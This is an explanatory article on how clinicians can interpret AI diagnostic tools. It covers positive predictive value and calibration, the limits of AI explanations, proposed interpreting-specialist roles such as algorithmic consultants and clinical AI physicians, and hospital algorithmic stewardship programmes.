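# Intermediary roles and new clinician skills for interpreting AI diagnostic tools

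## What an AI diagnostic tool tells a clinician, and what the clinician cannot check

An AI diagnostic tool is software that uses machine learning to detect, score or suggest a disease in a particular patient. Its developers show a program many past cases with known diagnoses and adjust it until its outputs match, rather than writing the diagnostic rules by hand. Some of these tools mark suspicious spots on scans, some estimate the chance that a patient will fall seriously ill, and the newest write out possible diagnoses in ordinary prose. A clinician then has to decide what to do about the result, usually without being able to follow how the software reached it.

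Older diagnostic programs, such as MYCIN and its relatives in the 1970s and 1980s, ran on rules that experts had written down, so a doctor could in principle read the rule behind a recommendation. The programs were still not widely adopted. According to *Meeting the Moment*, a paper from the US National Academy of Medicine, they were hard to update and separate from the main clinical record, and doctors had to retype long lists of findings.

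Writers on medicine, ethics and law disagree about what to do when clinicians cannot see the rules an AI tool follows. Some want an interpreting specialist, a new kind of expert who advises other clinicians on what an AI result means for a particular patient. Others want every clinician to learn to interpret the tools, a skill that schools and professional bodies can teach and assess. A third group argues that neither approach will work, because expertise and training do not let anyone follow steps that the software does not show. The interpreting specialist is one example of an intermediary, a person who stands between an AI tool and the clinician or patient who must act on its result.

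### How widely clinicians use these tools

The American Medical Association's (AMA's) *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Seventeen percent said they used AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), reported that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. According to the survey report, that figure combines the 72% who named at least one use and the 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. Most of the named uses are reading and paperwork. For example, 39% of physicians use AI to summarise research and standards of care, and 30% use it to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes.

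These figures are self-reported, and the AMA changed its questions between waves, so the rise from 12% to 17% is only a rough estimate. The figures also average over specialties, and a psychiatrist has far less use for a tool that reads scans than a radiologist does. In the same survey, 27% of respondents had received no AI training from any source, only 11% of those with some training described it as "a lot", and 92% wanted more. When the AMA asked which regulatory action would most increase their trust in AI, 31% put clear liability frameworks first. Most respondents (88%) were at least mildly worried that doctors would lose skills.

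The other common yardstick is the list of AI-enabled devices kept by the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from a life-sciences consultancy, reports 1,614 entries as of the 4 September 2026 update, which matches the round number in the title of Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Most authorisations are in radiology. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release about a peer-reviewed count, attributes 1,094 of the 1,430 authorisations up to December 2025 to the FDA's radiology panel.

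The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices is only a rough guide to diagnostic AI. The FDA compiles it by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and warns that it is not comprehensive. Many of the listed devices also don't diagnose anything. *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* (Carey) reported that the most frequent product type among 211 newly listed devices was software for managing and processing images. Authorisation also doesn't show that any hospital uses a device. The list excludes software that falls outside device regulation, which probably accounts for much of the everyday use of language models. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) gives the example of OpenEvidence, a service that answers doctors' medical questions and, by the company's own estimate, is used daily by 40% of US doctors.

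### From scan to flag

Suppose a man has a chest CT scan at a hospital that uses software to detect lung nodules, small growths that are mostly harmless but occasionally cancerous. The software receives the scan as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. Its model performs a long series of calculations, using a very large number of settings fixed during training, to turn the grid into a single score of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer has set the threshold at 0.5, so the software flags the scan. A radiologist reads the scan with the flag in view, considers what she knows about the patient, such as his age, whether he smokes and what last year's scan looked like, and either acts on the flag or overrides it.

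Choosing a threshold means choosing which errors to prefer, because a lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. The developer usually sets it long before the scan arrives, and the clinician may never see the underlying score. In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2023) reviewed the 104 image-reading products that the FDA had cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. They classed 59% as triage tools, which move suspicious scans up the reading queue. A triage tool gives a yes or a no for the whole scan and does not mark the location of the suspected problem. Another 19% were detection tools, which draw marks on the image. Most of the rest attached a score or a category to a lesion or a case. The FDA's list has doubled since October 2023, so these shares may have changed.

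A busy clinician may infer too much from the absence of a flag. McNamara and colleagues cite a letter in which the FDA reminded health care providers that triage software for blocked large arteries in the brain is not diagnostic and cannot rule out a blockage.

Clinicians differ in how they respond to a flag. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study of 14 radiologists at a German hospital that used an AI tool for stroke. Some questioned the tool's result whether or not it agreed with their own reading. Others relied on it when it confirmed what they already thought, and others found no benefit in it. The study cannot show how common each response is, because it covered only 14 people in one hospital. A separate worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result when other available evidence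 should have raised doubt. Researchers have tested for this bias in experiments on clinicians.

### What a flag is worth

Two numbers usually describe a tool's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged. Both start from people whose true condition somebody already knows. The clinician is in the opposite position: she knows about the flag and wants to know about the disease. The number she needs is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, and it depends on how common the disease is among the people scanned:

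positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In a hypothetical example, a lung-nodule tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 people in a screening programme, where 1% have cancer, and on 1,000 people in a referral clinic, where 10% do.

| Illustrative figures | Screening programme | Referral clinic |
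|---|---|---|
| People with cancer | 10 | 100 |
| Cancers flagged | 9 | 90 |
| People without cancer flagged | 99 | 90 |
| All flags | 108 | 180 |
| Flags that are right | 8.3% | 50% |
| Cancers with no flag | 1 | 10 |

The same software shows the same flag in both places, but a flag correctly indicates cancer only one time in twelve in the screening programme, compared with about half the time in the referral clinic.

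The effect of a flag is easier to see in odds. Dividing the tool's sensitivity by its false-alarm rate (0.9 ÷ 0.1) gives 9, so a flag multiplies the odds of cancer by nine wherever those two rates hold. In the screening programme, the odds rise from 1:99 to 1:11. In the referral clinic, they rise from 1:9 to even. The tool supplies the factor of nine, but someone who knows the local patients has to supply the starting odds. The factor can also change, because sensitivity and specificity often vary from place to place. Cancers in a referral clinic, for instance, may be larger and easier to spot.

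A different threshold would not solve the screening programme's problem. If the developer raised it so that sensitivity fell to 80% and specificity rose to 95%, the tool would flag 8 cancers and about 50 healthy people. The share of correct flags would rise to roughly 14%, but the tool would miss two cancers instead of one.

Calibration also matters for tools that print a probability. A tool is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% chance of disease, about 20 in every 100 turn out to have it. If the developer had tuned the nodule tool in the referral clinic and it printed "50%" beside each flag, that number would be about right in the clinic but would overstate the risk sixfold in the screening programme, even if the tool still ranked patients in a sensible order. A clinician looking at one scan would have no way to notice the error.

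A tool's accuracy can also change after installation because the hospital's patients, equipment or practice have changed, which is called drift. If the referral clinic began to accept patients at much lower risk, the share of correct flags would fall from 50% towards 8%, even if the software stayed the same. *Meeting the Moment* urges hospital leaders to evaluate tools regularly and to work with developers on updates as prevalence and risk factors change. This is work for a steward, the person or team that selects, tests, monitors and withdraws a hospital's AI tools.

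### The answer, the reasoning and the track record

A clinician could check an AI diagnostic tool in three ways. She could check its answer by examining the same evidence herself, for example by looking at the scan again. She could check its reasoning by following the model's steps from data to result. Or she could check its track record by reading how it performed on earlier patients. People who say that a clinician "cannot check" a tool may mean any of these, and much of the disagreement about intermediaries and training arises because they mean different ones. Which checks are possible also varies from tool to tool.

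| Tool | The answer | The reasoning | The track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan reader | Open to anyone who can read the scan | Closed | Partly open |
| Machine-learned score for a future event | Closed at the moment of decision | Closed in most cases | Partly open |
| Language model that writes reasons | Open in part, claim by claim | Closed, though it looks open | Barely open |

AI tools that read scans are opaque, meaning that the user cannot follow how they get from data to result. A radiologist who obtained every setting inside the model would have a huge table of numbers, none of which stands for "irregular edge" or "new since last year". Developers sometimes add an explanation, which is extra output meant to show why the tool gave its result. McNamara and colleagues classified these explanations and found that by far the most common type showed location, such as a box or a heat map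 over the suspicious area. Five products described the finding in words (such as "round"), five gave measurements, and one displayed similar reference images. None showed how the image would have to change to reverse the result, a technique popular in research. The largest group of products offered no explanation, mainly because triage tools don't provide one.

A box around a nodule shows a radiologist where to look so she can judge for herself, but it does not explain why the model scored that spot at 0.62. This may not matter much to her, since she can see the nodule. It matters more to a family doctor who receives the result and cannot read a CT scan, and for any tool that detects patterns too faint for people to see. With such a tool, a clinician who looks again and finds nothing still does not know whether the tool was right.

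A risk score may not correspond to anything a clinician can see in an image. In late November 2026, Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) listed new software that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer up to five years ahead from tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammogram. If she has no cancer today, a radiologist cannot confirm or refute a prediction about 2031 by re-examining the image. Waiting also settles little, because a woman given a 4% risk will probably stay healthy whether the score is correct or far too high. Only results from many patients can distinguish the two, so checking a risk score nearly always means checking its calibration in a group.

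Hospital scores for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have the same difficulty over a shorter period. *Meeting the Moment* describes tools that detect signs of sepsis 12 to 48 hours earlier than traditional methods. A doctor can examine the patient when the alert arrives, but an early alert is useful because it can come while the examination is still normal. If she gives antibiotics and the patient stays well, the alert may have been false or the treatment may have worked, and she will not find out which. Some risk scores add up a handful of published factors, and a clinician can calculate those by hand. She cannot do this with a score that a network derives from an image or from thousands of entries in a record. A list of "influential factors" printed beside such a score is an explanation in the sense above, but it does not let her retrace the calculation.

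The clinician can still look at a tool's track record, but many tools have little evidence behind them. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), a review in PLOS Digital Health, covers every AI device that the FDA had cleared up to 5 December 2025. Searches of trial registries and the medical literature linked 34 of them to a registered prospective trial, which sets out its plan and then follows patients forward. Three devices had results on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Industry led 32 of the 34 trials, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*. The same article explains that the FDA's usual route to market, known as 510(k), requires the developer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one that already exists.

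The other devices may still have been tested. McNamara and colleagues point out that a triage tool needs a study of its standalone accuracy to gain clearance, so a clinician can often find its sensitivity and specificity. But those figures describe patients at other hospitals, and they appear in a public summary that, as Carey reports, omits most of what the developer submitted. To work out what a flag means in her own clinic, she needs to repeat the calculation from the lung-nodule example with her own clinic's prevalence.

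Language models complicate all three checks. Suppose a doctor describes a breathless patient with swollen ankles, and the model suggests heart failure and gives four reasons. She can test the suggestion against the patient and each reason against a textbook, and if they hold up she has grounds for the diagnosis. But she still can't tell how the model reached it. The model generates its reasons as likely text, just as it generates the diagnosis, so they may not describe the computation behind the suggestion. An odd phrase in the referral letter may have led to the suggestion, and the model may then have generated textbook reasons for it. It is easy to trust a well-written explanation as much as a colleague's reasoning because the two look alike, whereas a heat map looks like a machine's output.

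The record of such a tool is also hard to establish. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which includes language models, and invited comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sets out the agency's reasons for treating these devices separately. They accept open-ended questions, can give different outputs for similar inputs, and may change whenever someone alters the underlying model or its instructions. Many use another company's model, and little is known about its training data. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that their errors can look entirely credible, and that the agency accepts that some users may rely on wrong outputs without noticing the errors.

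Since no one can test every possible question, the FDA is considering an approach closer to how medicine examines trainees: a benchmark of knowledge, safety and communication, then confirmation under real or clinically representative conditions. The paper does not commit the agency to this approach. A good result would apply only to the version tested, so a clinician would need to know whether she is still using that version.

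## Proposals for specialists who interpret AI results for other clinicians

To work out what an AI tool's flag means for a patient, a doctor has to find out how the tool performed in testing, decide whether those results apply to the patient and redo the calculations for her own clinic. Few doctors have time for this, and many have no training in it. Three groups have proposed giving the job to specialists, who would also do other work. In 2019, the anthropologist Amelia Fiske, the medical ethicist Alena Buyx and the policy scholar Barbara Prainsack proposed the health information counselor, though their proposal is only partly about AI. In 2025, Jayson Marwaha and colleagues proposed the algorithmic consultant, and Arjun Mahajan and David Bates proposed the clinical AI physician.

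### Health information counselors

Fiske, Buyx and Prainsack started from the data that patients bring with them. *Health Information Counselors*, their original 2019 article in Academic Medicine, describes a "data jungle" that health professionals lack the time and training to guide patients through. A patient may arrive with heart rates from a watch, advice from a forum or a genetic test bought online, and somebody has to decide which of these matter.

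Fiske, Prainsack and Buyx (2019), in *Data Work*, illustrate the problem with invented cases. In one, a woman who is thinking of having a child hears that a test her brother bought shows he may carry a genetic condition. She cannot tell from the company's leaflet how accurate the test would be for someone with her Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry, and she doubts that her family doctor is the right person to ask. In another, a hospital asks an elderly patient to join a scheme that calculates predictive health and frailty scores, and he does not understand what he would be agreeing to.

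*Data-driven Medicine Needs a New Profession*, by Prainsack, Buyx and Fiske, proposes counselors who would advise both doctors and the patients those doctors refer. The counselors would train in a dedicated postgraduate programme covering statistics, data quality assessment, communication, insurance systems and data privacy law. They would also know enough clinical medicine to tell whether a piece of data bears on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. This suggests that they need not be doctors, although the paper also calls the role a medical specialty. They would sometimes advise against another test or further data collection.

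The paper argues that it is unfair and unrealistic to expect doctors to take this on, because many are already overworked. In its survey of health professionals in Schleswig-Holstein, in northern Germany, respondents complained repeatedly about the time they spent explaining why an online genetic test or an unproven therapy was irrelevant.

*Data Work* extends the counselor's reasoning to algorithms. It recommends asking which data a system learned from, who is missing from them, and what was lost in converting them to a form a computer could use. These are good questions about any AI diagnostic tool, but the paper does not explain how to turn the answers into advice about one result. It also leaves open how counselors would be paid, and it concedes that no single measure, including the new profession, would be enough. Because patients would need a medical referral to see a counselor, the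 woman with the carrier test would first have to go to the family doctor she is unsure about asking.

### The algorithmic consultant

Marwaha and colleagues, in npj Digital Medicine, start from the tools a hospital already owns. They model the new role on the clinical pharmacist, who advises doctors on difficult prescriptions and helps manage the formulary, the list of drugs the hospital stocks. CTeL's *The AI Revolution in Medicine Needs a Translator. Here's Why*, an enthusiastic summary from a telehealth policy group, describes the two corresponding parts of the new job.

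At the bedside, the consultant would help a doctor choose a model for a particular question and turn its output into a recommendation that fits the patient. She would compare the people in the model's training data with the hospital's patients, read the technical papers and any local test results, and allow for known weaknesses in the tool and in human judgement. She could also offer help before a doctor asks. Marwaha and colleagues imagine alerting her when entries in the electronic record suggest that a colleague is using a model badly, much as hospital systems already alert pharmacists to a doubtful dose.

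The other half of the job is stewardship, which includes vetting tools, deciding who may use them, monitoring them and retiring them. A good reason to give both halves to one person is that a consultant who tested the nodule software on local scans last month can answer a doctor's question about it right away. An adviser who had no part in the testing would have to piece together the evidence while the doctor waited.

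Marwaha and colleagues propose training consultants by adding a track to existing fellowships in clinical informatics, the medical subspecialty concerned with health records, data and decision support. The curriculum would cover probability, data science, the limits of explanations and consultation skills. The hospital would presumably pay. They compare this expense to that of clinical pharmacy, where some services save money directly but much of the value comes from preventing harm. They add that a consultant would raise the return on AI systems and lower the legal risk of using them.

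### The clinical AI physician

Mahajan and Bates (2025), in *Clinical artificial intelligence*, want a physician in the role and put more weight on how AI tools change over time. A scanner performs much the same from year to year, but an AI tool can become less accurate when developers update the model or the patient population shifts, and a doctor may not notice. They list four skills: judging validation studies across different populations, watching for drift, managing updates, and explaining risk to patients and care teams. Managing updates includes working with change control plans, in which a developer sets out in advance how it may alter an approved tool.

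One example is a physician who must choose between lung cancer prediction models. One model works best with genetic data, another with imaging, and another only in certain groups of patients. To choose, the physician needs to know how each model performed and on which patients, which the scan does not show.

Mahajan and Bates describe the work as closer to a radiology or pathology consultation than to installing systems. They leave open whether it should become a separate specialty or a path within an existing one such as clinical informatics. They do not name a budget to pay for it, saying only that health systems, payers and regulators all have incentives to see that someone does it, since oversight affects liability, reimbursement and safety.

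Several proposals describe related roles. *Understanding and training for the impact of large language models* proposes "AI Specialist-Clinicians" who would help build and monitor models and consult on AI questions. *A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI* calls for a clinical AI specialty, based in a hospital department, with final accountability for deployment.

| | Health information counselor | Algorithmic consultant | Clinical AI physician |
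|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Fiske, Buyx and Prainsack, 2019 | Marwaha and colleagues, 2025 | Mahajan and Bates, 2025 |
| Who it is | A graduate of a new programme, probably not a doctor | A clinician with training in data science | A physician |
| Whom they advise | Patients and doctors | Doctors | Doctors, care teams and patients |
| Subject | Health data of every kind | The hospital's AI tools | AI tools, especially as they change |
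| Steward as well? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training | New postgraduate degree | Track in clinical informatics fellowships | New specialty or a path within informatics |
| Who would pay | Left open | The hospital, by implication | Health systems, payers or regulators |
| Closest existing role | Genetic counselor | Clinical pharmacist | Radiologist or pathologist |

### The argument behind the proposals

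The case for the two roles proposed in 2025 starts from the finding that doctors often do not improve when given the output of a model that outperforms them. CTeL cites two studies that Marwaha and colleagues rely on. In the first, by Brennan and colleagues (2019), an algorithm predicted surgical outcomes better than surgeons did, and by CTeL's account the surgeons did not improve when they saw its predictions. In the second, by Goh and colleagues (2024), a language model diagnosed better than clinicians, but clinicians who used it as an assistant did not improve significantly. Medical Economics reports that in a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

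Something evidently goes wrong between the AI result and the doctor's decision, but these comparisons do not show what. Doctors may misunderstand the output, in which case an interpreter could help, or they may understand it and reject it. Medical Economics describes a widespread tendency to override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, most strongly among highly trained experts. An interpreting specialist might overcome that distrust by vouching for a tool, but as another highly trained expert might also share it. Taken at face value, the 52 studies could even support removing the human from some decisions rather than adding another, which none of the proposers wants. The comparisons covered doctors with AI, doctors without it and AI alone, so they cannot show what an interpreter would have added.

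In reply to people who think every physician could learn to interpret AI tools, Mahajan and Bates say that the tools are too many and too technical, and that not every physician reads biopsies either. This is plausible for the details of particular products. But they also advise that training should teach principles of critical appraisal instead of mastery of any one platform, because platforms change so fast. Those principles are the easiest part to teach widely. The better reason for a specialist may be lack of time, which Fiske and colleagues cite. Even a doctor who knows how to appraise a validation study cannot do it in the middle of a clinic.

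One kind of AI specialist may also not be able to serve a whole hospital. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* concludes that each field that takes up AI will need its own literacy, local testing and monitoring, like those radiology has built over roughly a decade. An expert on tools that read heart tracings may be of little help with tools that read biopsies. Fiske and colleagues expected that their counselors would eventually specialise in one domain and refer other questions elsewhere.

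Finally, Mahajan and Bates argue that AI may lead to a new specialty, as imaging led to radiology, molecular tests to clinical genetics and tissue microscopy to pathology. They acknowledge that factors beyond the technology also shaped those fields. However, their examples are all technologies that ended up with specialists, so this history shows that a new specialty is possible but not that it is likely. Medicine has absorbed plenty of other technologies without creating specialists. For example, nurses read pulse oximeters, and doctors of nearly every kind learn to read electrocardiograms.

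*How AI will redefine care delivery* questions whether medicine still needs its present divisions. Specialties arose because no one person could master all of medical knowledge, the article argues, and generative AI is now very good at retrieving that knowledge. On that view, creating another specialty would be a step backwards. But an interpreting specialist would be needed mainly for reasoning that depends on a patient's particular history and circumstances, and the article concedes that current models are less reliable at this.

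### What earlier specialists can examine

A specialist who interprets AI results has nothing inside the tool comparable to a radiologist's image or a pathologist's slide. A radiologist can measure a nodule, compare it with last year's and disagree with a colleague who looked at the same image. CTeL relays a comparison of asking doctors to use raw AI output to asking a family doctor to read unprocessed MRI data without a radiologist. This is apt for the family doctor but misleading for the expert, because software turns MRI data into an image that a trained person can read, and nobody has found an equivalent picture of how a model reached an output such as 0.62.

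The interpreting specialist has to assess the tool from the outside. She can inspect the input and find out who the developer tested the software on and how it has performed locally. She can also change the input and see whether the output changes, for example by deleting an odd phrase from a referral letter and rerunning a language model. If the suggested diagnosis changes, she knows that the output depends on the phrase, but not why.

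When software reads a scan, the most valuable check is to look at the scan again, which the radiologist can already do. A specialist in interpreting AI results adds knowledge of the tool's track record. This specialist would have more to contribute on a five-year risk score, where looking again doesn't help. *Understanding and training for the impact of large language models* points out that radiologists help colleagues choose the right kind of scan and discuss unclear results with them, and an AI specialist could do the same for models.

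Clinical pharmacy is a closer match. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and pharmacists can still give sound advice about them because they know the trials, the interactions and the right doses for patients with poor kidney function. So opacity alone does not rule out useful expertise. But pharmacists rely on a large body of evidence on patients, and an algorithmic consultant would start with much less, because so few AI devices have a registered prospective trial. A drug also stays the same from year to year, while software may not. And a pharmacist can often tell from a blood test or the patient's response whether the dose was right, while a doctor who acts on an early sepsis alert may never find out whether it was correct. An algorithmic consultant could therefore work like a pharmacist only in a hospital that gathers its own evidence.

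Genetic counselors resemble the health information counselors that Fiske and colleagues propose, because they explain probabilities from a test somebody else ran to people who must make a decision. Genetic counselors can also question the result. *Genetic counsellors*, an Australian article, lists pursuing a review of a laboratory's variant classification among their contributions. A laboratory can reopen a classification because it rests on evidence that people can list and reweigh, whereas an AI developer has no comparable record to reopen for one patient's score.

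The history of genetic counseling suggests that a new profession may be slow to establish and hard to fund. Schwaninger, Heidemann and colleagues (2021) reported in *Prospects and challenges for the genetic counsellor profession in the German-speaking countries* that Germany, Austria and Switzerland had not yet established the profession, and that the first master's degree taught in German began only in 2019. Fiske, Buyx and Prainsack held posts in Munich and Vienna, so they were proposing a new counseling profession in countries that still lacked genetic counseling, the closest existing one. The United States has genetic counselors, but Medicare Part B, the public insurance that covers outpatient care mainly for older people, does not recognize them as providers. WEDI (2026), a group concerned with health data exchange, reported in July that bills in both houses of Congress would change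 this. The House bill had 24 co-sponsors and the Senate bill four.

### A consultation about one flag

Suppose the man whose chest scan scored 0.62 is a patient at the referral clinic from the lung-nodule example. The radiologist has described a small solid nodule that could be harmless or malignant. The chest physician knows that about half of the clinic's flags are right, and he calls an interpreting specialist to ask whether that applies to this patient. The details and figures that follow are hypothetical.

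She first asks whether the developer tested the tool on patients like this one. The public summary shows that the test patients were similar in age and smoking history but came from places where tuberculosis is rare, while this man grew up where it is common. Healed tuberculosis can leave nodules that look like cancer, so the software might raise more false alarms in people like him. She searches the hospital's records and finds 40 patients with his background who turned out not to have cancer. The software had flagged eight of them, or 20%, which is double the usual false-alarm rate. With so few patients, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 36%, so the true rate could be the same as everyone else's or more than three times as high.

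Then she checks the thickness of the scan's slices. The developer's instructions call for slices no more than 2 mm thick, but another hospital made this scan and sent 5 mm slices, which blur small details. She asks for thinner slices from the same scan and runs the software again. The new score is 0.60. If it had fallen to 0.45, the flag would have disappeared even though the man's lung had not changed, and she would have had to warn the physician that a score just below the threshold does not rule out a problem.

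The next step is to interpret the flag at this clinic's cancer rate. The figure of one in two is an average over all flags, from scores barely above the 0.5 threshold to scores near 1. If the hospital has kept the scores as well as the flags, she can separate the borderline flags from the high-scoring ones.

| Per 1,000 referral patients | Score 0.5 to 0.7 | Score above 0.7 | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|
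| Flagged, with cancer | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Flagged, without cancer | 54 | 36 | 90 |
| Share with cancer | 27% | 66% | 50% |

The man's score falls in the lower band, so the estimate is 27% rather than 50%. If people with his background have twice as many false alarms in that band, the estimate drops to 20 ÷ (20 + 108), or about 16%. The specialist reports a range of roughly 16% to 27% and explains that the lower end depends on only 40 patients.

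The physician and the patient decide what to do next, but her advice can inform their decision. A biopsy, which can puncture a lung, is easier to justify at 50% than at 16%. She can also suggest which further information would help most, which here is probably an old scan. If the nodule was there three years ago and has not grown, cancer is much less likely, whatever the software's score.

The specialist does not know why the tool gave a score of 0.60. If the radiologist was already suspicious because the nodule has an irregular edge, a flag based on the same edge adds almost nothing, while a flag based on something else is new evidence. The specialist cannot tell which happened with this scan. She could estimate how much the scores usually overlap with radiologists' own opinions only if the hospital had recorded both for many earlier patients. She also cannot say whether this man is among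 the minority of patients in his score band who have cancer, because that requires someone to examine the nodule.

Much of her work would also be the same for the next patient. A steward could work out the score bands once and set the software to print the right percentage beside each flag and reject thick slices automatically. Only the man's background, which nobody had anticipated, required a person. A hospital that prepared its tools well might therefore need far fewer consultations than you would expect from the number of flags.

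### Who else could do the work

Mahajan and Bates accept that people without clinical training can design and validate models, but argue that physicians "uniquely understand" how a model's output fits with clinical circumstances, systems of care and what patients want. The lung-nodule case gives this limited support. Someone without a medical degree could have read the public summary, checked the slices and done the sums. Recognizing that old tuberculosis might cause the software to err took clinical knowledge, but the chest physician already had it and could have supplied it in the conversation. "Uniquely" is also too strong because pharmacists and genetic counselors, who are not physicians, give expert advice on patients.

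The 2025 proposals may describe work that clinical informaticians already do. *A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI* says they do not, describing informatics as devoted to decision support rules rather than to machine-learned models that developers keep revising. The profession's own documents are hard to reconcile with that description. The American Board of Preventive Medicine's *Clinical Informatics Longitudinal Assessment Program* lists artificial intelligence and machine learning among its topics. *Hiring Clinical Informaticians*, a guide from the American Medical Informatics Association, says that the two-year fellowship includes experience with AI in health care and with evaluating decision support. It calls informaticians a bridge between clinical teams, IT departments and hospital leaders.

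Including a topic in a training programme does not guarantee that trainees become skilled in it. *Why do intensive care units in countries without board-certified clinical informatics specialists risk falling behind in the Artificial Intelligence era?* supports wider recognition of informatics, but says that most training programmes and certificates predate the spread of AI and do not meet present needs. It adds that even countries with recognised specialists do not have them in every hospital. Mahajan and Bates take a middle position, arguing that the skills needed to interpret AI results are related to informatics but distinct from it, and that new training could extend the existing programmes.

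Informaticians already have a claim to the steward's work, and most of the missing skills could be added to their fellowships, as Marwaha and colleagues propose. But informatics does not traditionally provide someone a doctor can call about a particular patient. That requires a new service, which a hospital could try with its existing staff, but it is a weak reason to create a specialty with its own examinations. Some critics doubt that even the service would help, because the interpreter may lack guidance just as the doctor does.

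### Posts and training in 2025 and 2026

Many programmes now have "clinical AI" in their names, but they vary greatly in depth. UCSD Health (2026) offers an accredited two-year clinical informatics fellowship with a strong AI element and takes two fellows a year. AIM-AHEAD's *Call for Proposals* (2025) announced a one-year fellowship in AI and machine learning, starting in September 2025, that clinicians could combine with their normal practice. In the United Kingdom, *Radiology AI training and assessment* describes clinical AI fellowships for trainee doctors, partly funded by Health Education England, the former national training body, that focus on introducing tools into practice.

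Other titles should be treated with more caution. The American College of Preventive Medicine has launched an AI "certification" course with ten self-paced modules, worth 11.5 continuing education credits. It may be a sensible introduction, but it is not equivalent to certification in a medical specialty. *Meet the 2026-2027 Doximity Clinical AI Fellows* (Phull, 2026) introduces more than 150 clinicians who will spend a year working with Doximity's product teams on the company's own AI software. A hospital that wanted independent advice on whether to trust that software would need to get it from someone else.

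The advertised aims of these programmes are building, selecting, evaluating or introducing tools. They do not include answering a colleague's question about one patient's result, which is the distinctive part of the 2025 proposals.

*Artificial intelligence and clinical informatics in UK ophthalmology training* surveyed 71 trainee eye doctors, and 35 of them hoped to include informatics or AI in a future consultant post. Of those 35, 71% preferred to practise mainly in an ophthalmic subspecialty, with a few sessions set aside for digital work. Among all the trainees, 37% were interested in fellowship-level training and 44% were not. This small survey of one specialty suggests that hospitals might more easily recruit an eye doctor to advise on eye software for a few sessions than a full-time clinical AI physician.

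## Proposals for hospital teams that choose and monitor AI tools

A steward could instead do much of an interpreting specialist's work, looking after the hospital's AI tools and leaving advice on individual patients to others. Proposals for this role since 2020 differ mainly in how much power they would give the steward.

### A committee, a department or a specialty

*The Case for Algorithmic Stewardship for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies* (Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte, 2020) makes the most modest proposal. It recommends that health systems set up "algorithmic stewardship" programmes modelled on antibiotic stewardship committees, which monitor prescribing across a hospital. The programmes would oversee AI tools so that hospitals use them safely, effectively and fairly for all kinds of patients. A hospital could probably run one with its existing staff.

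Cosgriff, Stone and colleagues (2020), in *The clinical artificial intelligence department*, want hospitals to have a full department for clinical AI, as they do for radiology. At the University of Pennsylvania, informal work between an X-ray pioneer and the surgeons grew into a division and then a department of radiology. Cosgriff and colleagues credit radiology departments with much of the technology's success, because they brought clinicians, engineers and managers together. A clinical AI department would test and monitor tools, and also build models, run fellowships and share control of the hospital's data. They argue that a hospital cannot just buy a model and switch it on, because someone has to recalibrate it for local patients. Radiology is an imperfect precedent, since a radiology department can charge for each scan it reads. Cosgriff and colleagues suggest that payers might reimburse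 AI work somewhat as they do laboratory tests.

*A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI* (2022) goes further, proposing that hospitals take over most regulation. Central regulators would oversee only the highest-risk tools, such as those that act without a clinician's review, and tools designed for national use, such as in a screening programme. The paper argues that central regulators cannot keep up with the number of tools or the changes each one needs as its data change, and that they cannot see the local conditions that make a tool fail. It projected 185 submissions to the FDA in 2025 and called that an underestimate. One July update of the FDA's list has since added 211 devices.

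Under distributed regulation, a new medical specialty of clinical AI would have "ultimate accountability" for deployment. If a hospital used a tool on the wrong patients, or kept using it after its accuracy fell, these specialists would be responsible. A separate body would oversee them, much as ethics boards oversee research on people. The paper concedes that none of this is feasible yet, because the specialty does not exist, hospitals lack shared data for testing, and local stewardship cannot work until courts or legislators settle who is liable. It also concedes that its plan would shift the burden of regulation to hospitals without reducing it.

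These two longer proposals are opinion pieces, and neither describes a hospital that has tried the arrangement. But some hospitals do run such programmes. For example, Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* describes how Duke University's health system evaluates and monitors the predictive models in its hospitals and clinics.

### Before a tool reaches patients

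A steward needs an inventory of the tools in use, which is hard to compile because many tools come inside other products. CHCF, a California health foundation, found race-based algorithms throughout the state's record systems, laboratories and clinical guidelines, with no consistent inventory of them. Not all of those algorithms are AI, but an AI tool bundled with a record system is just as easy to overlook. *A distributed approach* recommends that hospitals also record which patients each tool was used on. It notes that hospitals often cannot tell who has had a "dose of AI", although they usually know who received a new drug.

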